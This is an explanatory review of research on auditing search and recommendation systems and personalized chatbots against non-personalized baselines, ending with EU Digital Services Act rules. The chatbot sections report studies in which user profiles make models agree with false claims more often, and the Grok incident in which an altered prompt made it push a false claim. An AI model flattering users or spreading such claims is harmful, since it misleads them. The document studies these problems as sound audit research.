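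Participants still relied too much on the chatbot when they had access to the web. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and the choice depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This isn't good evidence that a second chatbot is the better check, because participants chose their own sources and may have turned to web search when they were least sure. They also earned the same small payment for right and wrong answers, which gave them little reason to check. Because everyone had web access, the experiment doesn't measure how many more errors people would have accepted without it.

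Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment on medical questions that included a group without AI. Among people given an AI answer, those who also searched the web agreed with it less blindly and became more accurate. But people with AI were less accurate overall than those without it. In another experiment, where people chose among several options, ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites than Google users and performed no worse. A second way of searching therefore seems most valuable when the first answer is wrong, which is also when people have the least warning that they need it.

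These tasks all have answers that can be graded as right or better. A direct test for exploratory search would give one group an AI chatbot, another a search engine and a third both, with the same time limit so that the third group couldn't do better just by reading for longer. Experts would list the main findings and arguments on the subject in advance, and the researchers would count how many each person missed. The researchers would also need to record what people typed into each tool, since both tools may leave out the same information when someone asks them the same slanted question.

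## Whether users notice the difference

A baseline protects readers directly only if they notice when what they are reading differs from it. Whether they notice depends a good deal on where the baseline is. Often readers can't see it and have only the page itself to judge by. Sometimes it is one click away, as with Google's "Web" filter. A few research tools have shown both versions on the same screen.

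### Slanted rankings with no baseline in view

The psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments on slanted search results with 4,556 undecided voters. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted it in testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine. Afterward they again said whom they would vote for.

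In the first four experiments, the candidates were Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election, whom the American participants hardly knew. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, listed six at a time over five pages of results, and only the order differed. Some people got the pages favoring Gillard first, others got those favoring Abbott first, and a control group got an order that favored neither.

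The researchers measured the effect as the percentage increase in votes for whichever candidate a person's ranking favored:

shift = (votes after − votes before) / votes before

In the large American experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people shown a slanted ranking chose the candidate it favored before searching, and 961 did afterward. The number choosing that candidate rose by 37.1 percent, which raised their share of the group from 50 to 69 percent.

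In some experiments the researchers also disguised the slant by moving one page that favored the other candidate up to third or fourth place.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift in votes | Showed awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
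| United States, online, opposing page in third place | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| India, during the 2014 national election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The effect was much smaller in India, where participants knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign. Even there, hardly anyone objected to the ranking.

The awareness figures are probably too low. The researchers avoided asking about bias directly, because a leading question can prompt people to report bias they never saw. They instead asked people whether anything about the results had bothered them, and counted as aware only those who said yes and then wrote a comment that indicated bias. So they counted anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it as unaware.

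Noticing the slant did not clearly protect people from it, either. In the large American experiment, the shift was 45.0 percent among the 120 people who showed awareness and 36.3 percent among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favored candidate is better. But 120 people are too few to establish that the two shifts differ. The researchers also did not assign awareness at random, so people who noticed the slant may have shifted more because they read more of the slanted pages.

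### Replications and a conflicting result

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), repeated the experiment with David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. Without any warning, the shift was 39.0 percent, close to the earlier 37.1 percent, and 8.1 percent of participants showed awareness.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, excluding anyone with strong beliefs about the subject. The shifts were 25.0 percent for artificial intelligence, 30.9 percent for fracking and 17.8 percent for sexual orientation, and the shares who noticed the slant were 38.2, 50.3 and 28.6 percent, respectively. The rankings were undisguised both here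 and in the 2017 experiment, where a far smaller share noticed the slant. How many people notice therefore seems to depend on the subject and the exact question as well as on the slant itself. Some people can detect slanted rankings, although in most of these experiments a majority gave no sign of doing so.

The evidence for the shift in opinion is also not all independent. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, and Epstein is an author of eight. One of the others, by Tim Draws and colleagues (2021), conflicts with the original result. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of slant. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. Draws and colleagues suspect that people adopt the majority view among the pages they open, rather than responding to the order itself.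 If so, a slanted ranking would matter mainly when it keeps people from reaching the other side's pages.

In all these experiments, researchers slanted the search results to test the effect, so the findings are not evidence that Google slants its results toward a candidate. They also measured opinions right after a single search, and Epstein and Li acknowledge that the effect may not last.

### Warnings and labels

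The 2017 study mainly tested warnings. Epstein and colleagues randomly assigned 3,600 people to see no warning, a banner at the top of the results naming the candidate the ranking favored, or the same banner plus a label beside each result showing which candidate that result favored.

| Condition | Shift in votes | Showed awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
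| Banner and a label on each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The banner alone cut the shift by 43 percent, and the banner with labels cut it by 65 percent. With labels, people spent noticeably more time on the 16th result, where the list changed from favoring one candidate to favoring the other. The labels apparently helped people find the pages in the list that favored the other candidate.

The last column also shows that the measure of awareness is weak. Even with a banner announcing the slant, fewer than a quarter of participants counted as aware. Some probably ignored the banner, but others may have read it, adjusted for it and had no complaint. With labels, the shift was similarly small whether people showed awareness (15.9 percent) or not (13.3 percent), so a label can apparently work on someone who never mentions bias.

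Specific labels seem to work better than general cautions. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on vaccination searches in which generic warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues fits this pattern, since people caught more errors when the AI tool highlighted its low-confidence figures.

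A specific label is possible only once someone has found the slant. Before the experiment, four raters had judged how much each web page favored each candidate. Epstein and colleagues used those ratings to apply the ranking-bias formula that Kulshrestha and colleagues developed for Twitter. On a scale from −5 to +5, the two slanted rankings scored −2.86 and +2.83, and the neutral one scored −0.39. An auditor would have seen the slant immediately, though most participants never mentioned it. But the raters covered only one query and 30 pages. A search engine would need ratings for billions of pages, on subjects where the sides are less clear than in a two-candidate race.

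Labels could also mislead. The neutral group saw a banner that correctly said the page did not appear to favor either candidate. If an automatic detector mistakenly put that message on a slanted page, readers might become less careful, a possibility the experiment did not test.

Only the neutral ranking, which alternated between pages for each candidate, prevented the effect entirely. Readers don't have to notice anything when this baseline is the default, but it suits few searches. Epstein and Li concede that an equal-time rule would make search results worthless in general, though they think it might be justified for political candidates.

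### Removing AI Overviews without telling users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested something closer to everyday use. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome and searched mainly with Google, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. Chance decided which of three versions of Google each person got:

- The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual.
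- For another 374, the extension hid every AI Overview.
- For the remaining 295, it redirected every search to Google's AI Mode.

When the extension hid an AI Overview, it moved the links up to close the gap, so the page looked like any other results page without a summary. Pages took about two seconds to load in each of the first two groups, according to PPC Land.

Google produced an AI Overview for about 41 percent of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the summary and 0.62 when the extension hid it. They clicked on no outside website in 73 percent of searches with the summary and 54 percent without it. These figures come from the June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reports it. The April version had 0.38 and 0.61 clicks.

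The summaries almost certainly caused the difference. On searches for which Google had no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that the researchers also switched people's assignments after the first two weeks. People then clicked less if they had started seeing the summaries and more if they had stopped. Position seems to matter too, because hiding a summary changed behavior only when it would have been at the very top of the page.

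The people without summaries used Google quite differently but hardly seemed to notice. In a survey at the end, more than 95 percent of both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who weren't sure and found that none had worked out what the extension did. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. They also searched about equally often.

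The 95 percent figure combines two answers, and someone who answered "not sure" may have sensed that something was missing. Still, the control group had no change to notice, so the similar answers in the two groups suggest that users barely noticed that the summaries were hidden. One likely reason is that most Google searches don't produce an AI Overview, so a page without one looks normal.

The finding applies only to summaries removed without an announcement. People might have reacted differently if they had seen a blank space where the summary had been, heard about the change from Google, or been able to turn the summaries off themselves. Visits to DuckDuckGo's AI-free page jumped after Google announced its redesign, which suggests that publicity can make people care about a change they might otherwise have missed.

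The satisfaction ratings don't show that the two versions were equally informative. Someone who never learns what a page left out has no reason to rate it lower. Agarwal and Sen reasonably conclude from the ratings that the summaries did not measurably improve people's experience of search. But the ratings would probably have been much the same if one version had omitted something important, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys to detect distortion would probably miss it.

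### A baseline one click away

Google users who doubt an AI Overview can often check it without leaving the page, because the ordinary links are just below. Most searches don't lead to such a check. When a summary appeared, almost three-quarters of searches ended without a visit to an outside website, and Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks. Many of those searches needed no check, and some people may have read the short descriptions under the links without opening them. But more than half of the same kinds of searches also ended without a click when there was no summary, so people often accept what the results page gives them whether or not AI wrote it.

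Epstein and Robertson's participants could also reach webpages favoring the other candidate in at most four clicks, on later pages of the same search results. In San Diego, participants still spent most of their time on the first page. Having the alternative available did little for them because nothing on the first page gave them a reason to look for it.

People do look for alternatives when a change is obvious and they dislike it. Many of the people Agarwal and Sen redirected to AI Mode removed the extension or found a way around it. Some installed other browser extensions that add a short code to each Google search to bring back a plain page of links. Those who stayed in AI Mode rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than the control group did. The true gap may be larger, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left by then.

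These participants wanted to escape AI Mode, though, and there is no sign that they used the plain page to check its answers. The same is probably true of many people who choose a chronological feed. An obvious design change can annoy people into switching, but an omission in a fluent answer is unlikely to. A baseline one click away therefore mostly helps people who are already suspicious.

### Both versions side by side

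A side-by-side display lets users see the difference without having to suspect it first. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, tried one with 40 Facebook users. Their tool, FeedVis, showed everything a user's friends had posted in one column and, in the other, only the posts Facebook had put in the user's News Feed.

Before seeing the display, 25 of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They had seen the ranked feed whenever they opened Facebook, but assumed it was complete because they had nothing to compare it with. Many were surprised and angry when they found out.

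Missing posts from close friends and family upset participants most, according to Eslami and colleagues. Participants had often noticed that they rarely heard from someone, but assumed the friend had chosen to leave them out. The paper's title quotes one participant's explanation for not seeing another person's posts. The display corrected a mistaken belief about a friendship, a benefit that counting shared items would not capture.

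The anger did not last, and by the end of the study most participants were satisfied with what their feeds contained. When the researchers contacted them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before they knew about the ranking. But they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this came from the display. Talking to researchers about the feed for an hour or more might make anyone feel more in control of it. Facebook also still chose the posts, so feeling more in control did not mean that participants had more control. Awareness of ranking is probably higher now than it was in 2015, so such a display would likely surprise a smaller share of people today. The study is better evidence that people can read a side-by-side comparison and care about what they find than of any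 lasting benefit.

Bobble, a browser extension that Xinyu Xing, Wei Meng and colleagues presented in 2014, offered a similar comparison for search. Whenever a user searched Google, Bobble sent the same query at the same time from computers in other parts of the world and under other conditions, then alerted the user to how the results differed. Over nine months, more than 170 people used it for over 75,000 searches. Xing and colleagues found some inconsistency in 98 percent of the results, mainly because of location.

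Bobble counted any inconsistency between places around the world, so its figure isn't comparable with the much lower one from Hannák and colleagues, who kept location fixed and subtracted the noise floor.

For an ordinary user, an alert that appears on 98 percent of searches is almost useless, because it doesn't show which searches are worth a second look. The problem would remain even without differences in location. In Grossman and colleagues' data, two runs of the same Google search shared roughly eight of nine links, so a display that marked every missing link would mark about one per page by chance alone. FeedVis had less of this problem because it compared the feed with a complete list of friends' posts, and a post was either in the feed or not.

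### What a visible difference leaves unexplained

Even when a difference is real, the two columns don't show what caused it. Suppose they show that a friend shared the report on the library closure but that it never reached the reader's feed. The ranker may have predicted that she wouldn't respond to it, she may have muted a word that appears in it, or the platform may have limited links to that newspaper for everyone. Only the first is personalization based on predicted interest, but all three look the same on the screen.

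Users form their own theories about how a feed chooses its posts. In *First I 'like' it, then I hide it*, Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of the News Feed algorithm's output. The interviews revealed ten such "folk theories." Several could have been partly right, since a ranker combines many signals, but a display of the ranker's output can't show which ones were. Someone who wrongly believes that Facebook hides posts from friends she never "likes" may also start liking posts she doesn't care about, which changes the data the ranker has about her.

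A search tool could narrow down the causes by automating the method of Hannák and colleagues. It could run three more searches alongside the user's own: an identical one to measure the noise, one logged out and one from another city. It could then label links that appear only when the user is logged in as depending on her account, and links that change between cities as depending on location. These labels would be specific, like the more effective ones in the 2017 experiment, and the tool would not have to judge which side a page favors.

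Labels on the differences between versions would still leave the reader to decide which version is better. A search for shops should rank those in her own city near the top, so a label about location should not worry her. Comparing versions also cannot reveal a slant they all share, so that slant would go unlabeled.

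## Chatbots with memory compared with the same model without it

To find out how a chatbot's knowledge of its user changed an answer, an auditor can put the same question to the stateless model, which is the same model without that knowledge.

### What the service adds to the question

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, describe the usual way that commercial chatbots personalize their answers. The service adds text about the user to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it replies. The model itself stays the same for everyone. If a nurse asks which companies she might like, the service may place a note about her job and part of an old conversation above her question. In mathematical terms, the stateless model draws its answer y from

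p(y | x)

and the personalized one draws it from

p(y | x, u)

where x is the question and u is the material about the user.

In ChatGPT, that material can come from saved memories, past chats, instructions the user has written, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, are short notes such as a dietary preference. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming," that also draws on old chats. The version it announced in June 2026 combines many conversations into a profile that it revises over time, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. For example, a plan to visit Singapore in July later becomes a record of a past trip.

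Users can't see everything that memory contributes. ChatGPT shows a summary of its memory and sometimes lists sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete. Memory can also change the web searches ChatGPT runs, so two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what the saved notes contain. Eighty ChatGPT users donated records they had requested under EU data protection law, and 65 of them had notes, 2,050 in all. The researchers found no request to remember anything in the messages that triggered 96 percent of the notes. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store," so they may have missed requests worded differently. About 52 percent of the notes described something psychological, most often a wish or a goal.

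Most notes had a basis in what users had said. A language model judged 77 percent to be direct statements or paraphrases, 14 percent to be logical inferences, and 9 percent to have weak support or none. For instance, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the 9 percent may reflect uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see. The paper's main accuracy figure, 84 percent, is less informative because it measures the share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, and common words usually do. The notes come from the saved-memory system, so they don't show how accurate the newer profiles are.

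### Running the comparison

OpenAI has published pairs of answers with and without memory. In one pair, the user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With a stored profile of a user who likes wildlife photography and dislikes cramped seating, it recommends a bird park and a night safari, and advises skipping Sentosa. The personalized plan is probably more useful to that traveler. The comparison also shows that the profile pushed food markets, which feature throughout the general plan, to last place in the personalized ranking.

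One pair of answers is weak evidence, however, because chatbots have such a high noise floor. The remedy is to ask many times on each side and compare shares. Suppose the nurse asks her question about companies 20 times on each side, and Tesla appears in 18 answers without memory and in 7 with it. The difference is 55 percentage points. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

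√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only five answers on each side, the standard error would be about 25 points, and the same gap would be much less convincing. The auditor should also alternate between the two versions. Otherwise, if the company updates the model halfway through, the update could look like an effect of memory.

ChatGPT users can now make this comparison themselves. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they can choose "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message in a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories. Notebookcheck dates this choice to August 27, 2026. Before then, temporary chats provided only the unpersonalized baseline, and asking the question in an ordinary chat could add to the memory being tested. The unpersonalized setting also turns off plugins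 and the user's own instructions, so isolating the effect of memory requires turning them off in the personalized chat too.

### What 800 users saw

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, made the comparison with real accounts. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini to each paste 13 questions into new chats and copy back the answers. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and companies. The other four came from standard tests of medical knowledge and ethics. The researchers also repeatedly put the same questions to stateless versions of the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the companies' APIs.

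The recommendations real users received were more varied than the stateless ones on all nine questions. When asked which companies the user might like, the stateless model named Tesla 93 percent of the time and the clothing company Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in users' own accounts.

Without the stateless answers, there would have been no way to tell that the answers from users' accounts departed from a nearly fixed list. But an auditor who queried only the stateless model would have reported that the chatbot recommends Tesla to almost everyone, when about two-thirds of users got an answer that didn't mention it. The baseline is therefore necessary for measuring personalization, but misleading as a description of what users see. It also isn't neutral, because the stateless model strongly favors certain companies, naming the same ones in nearly every answer.

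Personalization may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups differed in other ways:

- Users asked their questions in an app and the researchers used an API. An app can add instructions of its own and use different settings.
- The survey told ChatGPT users to turn memory on. It also invited them to write custom instructions if they wanted to use them in daily life, so some accounts may have become more personalized just before the test.
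- Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only half finished. Some didn't want to log in, and others found the chatbot too slow.
- Some participants didn't follow the procedure. The researchers checked 50 links to ChatGPT conversations and found 32 that worked and led to the right question. Four of the 32 contained earlier messages, although participants were supposed to start a new chat each time.

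The design also leaves open how much accounts differ, because each answered each question only once. The 35 percent figure could mean that every account had a 35 percent chance of naming Tesla. In that case, the app's answers would be more varied than the API's, and memory might play no part. It could also mean that 35 percent of accounts would name Tesla every time. Asking each account twice would help distinguish these possibilities. The two answers would always agree on whether to name Tesla if each account had a fixed answer, but only about 55 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²) if all accounts were alike. Repeating the questions in each person's unpersonalized chat would also remove the difference between app and API.

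Wang and colleagues also simulated users by giving the stateless model an old conversation from a public collection or a short invented profile. Profiles tended to make the recommendations even more varied than those of real users. On 514 exam questions, scores varied across ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in its stateless runs. However, any extra text might distract a model, even if it doesn't describe the user, and the test didn't control for this.

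### Agreement with the user

A chatbot that knows its user might say what the user wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a more serious worry than varied shopping advice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

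The Meta researchers sent the same 3,298 messages to 14 models and changed only what came before them. Each message targeted an invented user's personality and contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched people's judgments about 92 percent of the time.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
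|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile of the user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile of the user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The last row is the control that the exam test lacked. Long technical text made the models slightly less agreeable, so length can't explain why personal material made them more agreeable. With no added material, the models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time, so a matching profile raised the rate by roughly a third.

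All 14 models became more agreeable when they had the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average therefore can't replace a test of a particular chatbot. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, so an audit that always opens a new chat could overstate the profile's effect late in a long one.

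This is good evidence that a profile can make a model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the users were invented, the messages were written to invite agreement, and real memories may be sparse or out of date.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on the same prompts with and without a random description of the user's age, education, personality and other traits. Another model compared each pair of answers. In the table, 50 percent means the description made no difference.

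| Setting | Quality compared | Personalized answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging the user's conduct | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging the user's conduct | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

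When giving advice, models with a description of the user were warmer than those without one, but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In a debate, they conceded more. Kelley and Riedl suggest that an adviser can use personal details to diagnose the problem, while between equals the same details make getting along more important. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether personalization makes a chatbot more independent, depending on whether they tested only requests for advice or only debates.

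The percentages show how often the judge saw a difference but not how large it was, and becoming more open to someone's argument is not always a mistake. In ten-round debates with the same model on both sides, describing the opponent to the model did not make it abandon its position significantly more often. It did abandon its position more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. Some of the risk may therefore come from how people argue, which turning off memory would not change.

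Both studies found that unrelated text does not have the same effect as personal material, although Kelley and Riedl checked this in only one model. The studies disagree about profiles irrelevant to the question. Kelley and Riedl's random descriptions had clear effects in debates, while a different user's profile hardly changed the results in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. The studies' different measures probably explain part of this disagreement, since a slightly more accommodating tone would count in a side-by-side comparison but would not turn a correction into inappropriate agreement.

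### Factual errors from a user's history

Sun and colleagues studied cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. To provoke such errors, they paired 500 users' chat histories with factual questions that were on similar subjects but could not be answered from the histories.

In a simulation of how memory affects learning, small language models played students and questioned larger models, which played teachers, about 100 facts that the students did not know. Students whose teacher had a user's chat history ended up 10.5 percent less accurate on average than students whose teacher had none.

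The two teachers also received different instructions. The personalized teacher was told to answer concisely on the basis of the chat history, and the other to explain in detail, as if to a beginner. Some of the drop may therefore come from worse teaching. In the main tests, too, the models were told to answer from chats that did not contain the answer. The results show that irrelevant history can mislead a model that has been told to rely on it, but they don't reliably show how often ChatGPT makes such errors. A fairer test would give both versions the same instructions and add unrelated text of equal length to the baseline.

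Sun and colleagues propose building the baseline into the chatbot. A detector examines the model's internal activity for signs that the history is distorting a factual answer. If it finds them, the system removes the history's influence. With one version of Meta's Llama model, this raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.8 percent, but accuracy on questions that needed the history fell from 35.6 to 25.6 percent. A second version of the system, which removed the history only in riskier cases and made smaller corrections in others, scored 80.4 percent on the factual questions and 34.8 percent on those that needed the history. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on questions constructed the same way as the test questions, so it may work less well on questions people ordinarily ask.

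### Testing one memory at a time

Most of these comparisons add or remove a whole profile or history, so they can't show which detail caused a problem. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memories individually, before the chatbot saves them. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant suitable for a vegetarian colleague. The chatbot wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian, and weeks later it won't help the user find a steakhouse for a birthday.

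Their test has four steps:

1. A model writes three questions that the user might ask later. The memory should help with one, make no difference to another, and be a tempting mistake to use in the third.
2. The chatbot answers each question without the memory (the control) and with it (the treatment).
3. A judge that doesn't know which answer is which picks the better one. A separate check decides whether the memory caused the difference.
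4. The memory gains or loses points for each question, and the chatbot saves it if the total is positive.

A memory gains 1 point if it improves the answer to the relevant question, loses 0.5 if it intrudes on the unrelated one, and loses 1.5 if it causes an error in the risky one. A memory that improves the relevant answer but causes an error in the risky one scores −0.5, so the chatbot discards it.

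The method matched people's decisions on 75.2 percent of 1,079 possible memories. People wanted to keep most of these memories, so saving everything would have done almost as well, matching 72.2 percent. A fairer measure averages the success rates for memories people wanted to keep and those they did not. The method scored 64.2 percent on that measure, and saving everything would score 50 percent. The test also generates only one answer with memory and one without, and relies on the judges to rule out chance. Repeating each question would make the test more dependable but would mean generating and judging more answers.

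Auditors could use the three kinds of question without the scoring. A question that should have the same answer for everyone, such as what temperature water boils at, is especially useful because any consistent difference in the answers is a sign that the profile is influencing them when it shouldn't.

### Changes that reach every user

Comparing a chatbot's answers with and without memory, like comparing logged-in and logged-out search results, misses anything that changes both versions in the same way. Suppose a company's instruction makes its chatbot repeat a false claim in 80 percent of its answers on some subject, with or without memory. The comparison would show no difference, even though the chatbot is misleading users in both cases.

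Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a problem of this kind in May 2025. Users of X can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. On May 14, many of its replies brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white people there are victims of a genocide. The Associated Press reported that Grok did this in exchanges about a streaming service, video games and baseball. On May 15, xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt early on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

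The altered instruction was in the bot's prompt and did not depend on information about a particular user, so comparing Grok's replies to different people, or its replies with and without a user's history, would probably not have revealed it. Querying the underlying model through an API might have worked, because the query would not have included the reply bot's instructions. This difference between app and API complicates Wang and colleagues' results, but it would have been useful here. An auditor could also have compared the replies with Grok's answers to the same questions a week earlier, or with answers from another company's chatbot.

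xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can compare one version with the next, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and it does not show changes made through training.

People noticed the altered prompt quickly because South Africa was appearing in Grok's replies about baseball. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect it.

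## The legal right to a non-profiled option and how it is checked

Most of the baselines described so far exist because a researcher built them or a company chose to offer them. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to let people turn profiling off. Legislators wrote the rule to give users a choice, but it could also give auditors a baseline that companies can't simply withdraw. It would serve that purpose only if the option works as described and someone checks that it does.

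### Who must offer what

Article 27 of the DSA covers online platforms of every size except those run by small businesses. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria it uses to choose and order content. If it offers several ways of ordering, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from where the content appears. Article 27 does not require a platform with only one way of ordering content to add another.

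Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must provide at least one option without profiling for each recommender system they use (the text is reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*). A company with separate systems for its home feed, short videos and comments therefore needs an option for each. A Dutch court took this view in a case against Meta, according to *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper. The court found that letting people search for short videos without profiling was not enough.

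Users have to ask for the option. Christel Schaldemose, who led work on the law in the European Parliament, proposed that platforms leave personalized recommendations off until a user turned them on. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) recounts that this proposal failed and was replaced by the requirement to offer one alternative.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, later came close to reviving the proposal. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) wrote that very large services should present both options equally when someone first uses the service, and should leave profiling off by default until the person chooses it. The board relies partly on data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more data than they need. But a court might reject the board's reading, because Article 38 contains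 no rule about defaults and legislators had already turned one down.

### What "not based on profiling" permits

The DSA takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. As the EU General Court explained in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests, behavior or health. The definition depends on what a system does with a person's data, regardless of how complex the system is.

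A most-popular list easily qualifies as a non-profiled option. The EDPB's example is an online shop that shows everyone its bestselling products first, without using any data about the visitor. A chronological feed does use personal data, since the platform has to know which accounts someone follows, but it uses that data only to look up posts and doesn't predict anything about the person.

By the same reasoning, a company could probably comply by using a neural network that predicts what the average user will click on, as long as the network receives no data about the person viewing the page. Outsiders would find this ranker as hard to understand as the one it replaced. The General Court noted that Article 38 lets companies decide how to present products within the non-profiled option.

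This freedom to choose the alternative makes companies difficult to compare. If an auditor finds a wider gap between the profiled and non-profiled feeds on one platform than on another, the first platform may personalize more heavily, or it may have chosen an alternative less similar to its profiled feed. If the alternative is a popularity list, it will also reflect what the profiled feed has made popular.

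### What TikTok, Meta and YouTube built

TikTok and Meta announced their options in August 2023, just before the new duties began to apply to them. YouTube tied its option to an existing setting for viewing history.

| Service | What users see without profiling | Use as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Popular videos from the user's area and around the world in the main feed; newest first in the "Following" feed | The main feed should be much the same for everyone in an area |
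| Facebook and Instagram | Posts, stories and short videos from followed accounts, newest first | Depends on the user's follow list; leaves out posts from strangers |
| YouTube | Nothing on the home page; suggestions beside a video that is playing | None for the home page |

The description of YouTube comes from *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi) filed with the Belgian regulator in March. The complaint is based on tests of YouTube's website and Android app in February. To get recommendations without profiling, users had to turn off their watch history, which many people use to find old videos. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the app, and no screen mentioned that a non-profiled option existed.

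YouTube users who managed to turn off their history found an empty home page with a prompt to turn it back on, which took two clicks. EDRi argues that the home page has its own recommender system and therefore needs its own non-profiled alternative, such as a list of the most-watched videos. The argument seems strong, because Article 38 requires an option for *each* system. YouTube could reply that the page no longer has a recommender system to replace, since it recommends nothing there, but it is hard to describe losing all recommendations as getting another version of them.

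EDRi's complaint is one side's account, but it does show that a better design is feasible. LinkedIn, also a very large platform under the DSA, has a menu at the top of its feed that lets users choose "Most relevant first" or "Most recent first." PeerTube, a small open-source video service, lets people sort by date, popularity or likes.

It is harder to find out how many people use any of these options. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large services, was itself looking for contractors to study how often users switch to a non-profiled system. The nearest figure is the 24 percent of American X users who had the chronological feed in the 2023 experiment. That option was a tab at the top of the screen, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people use options they have to find in a settings menu.

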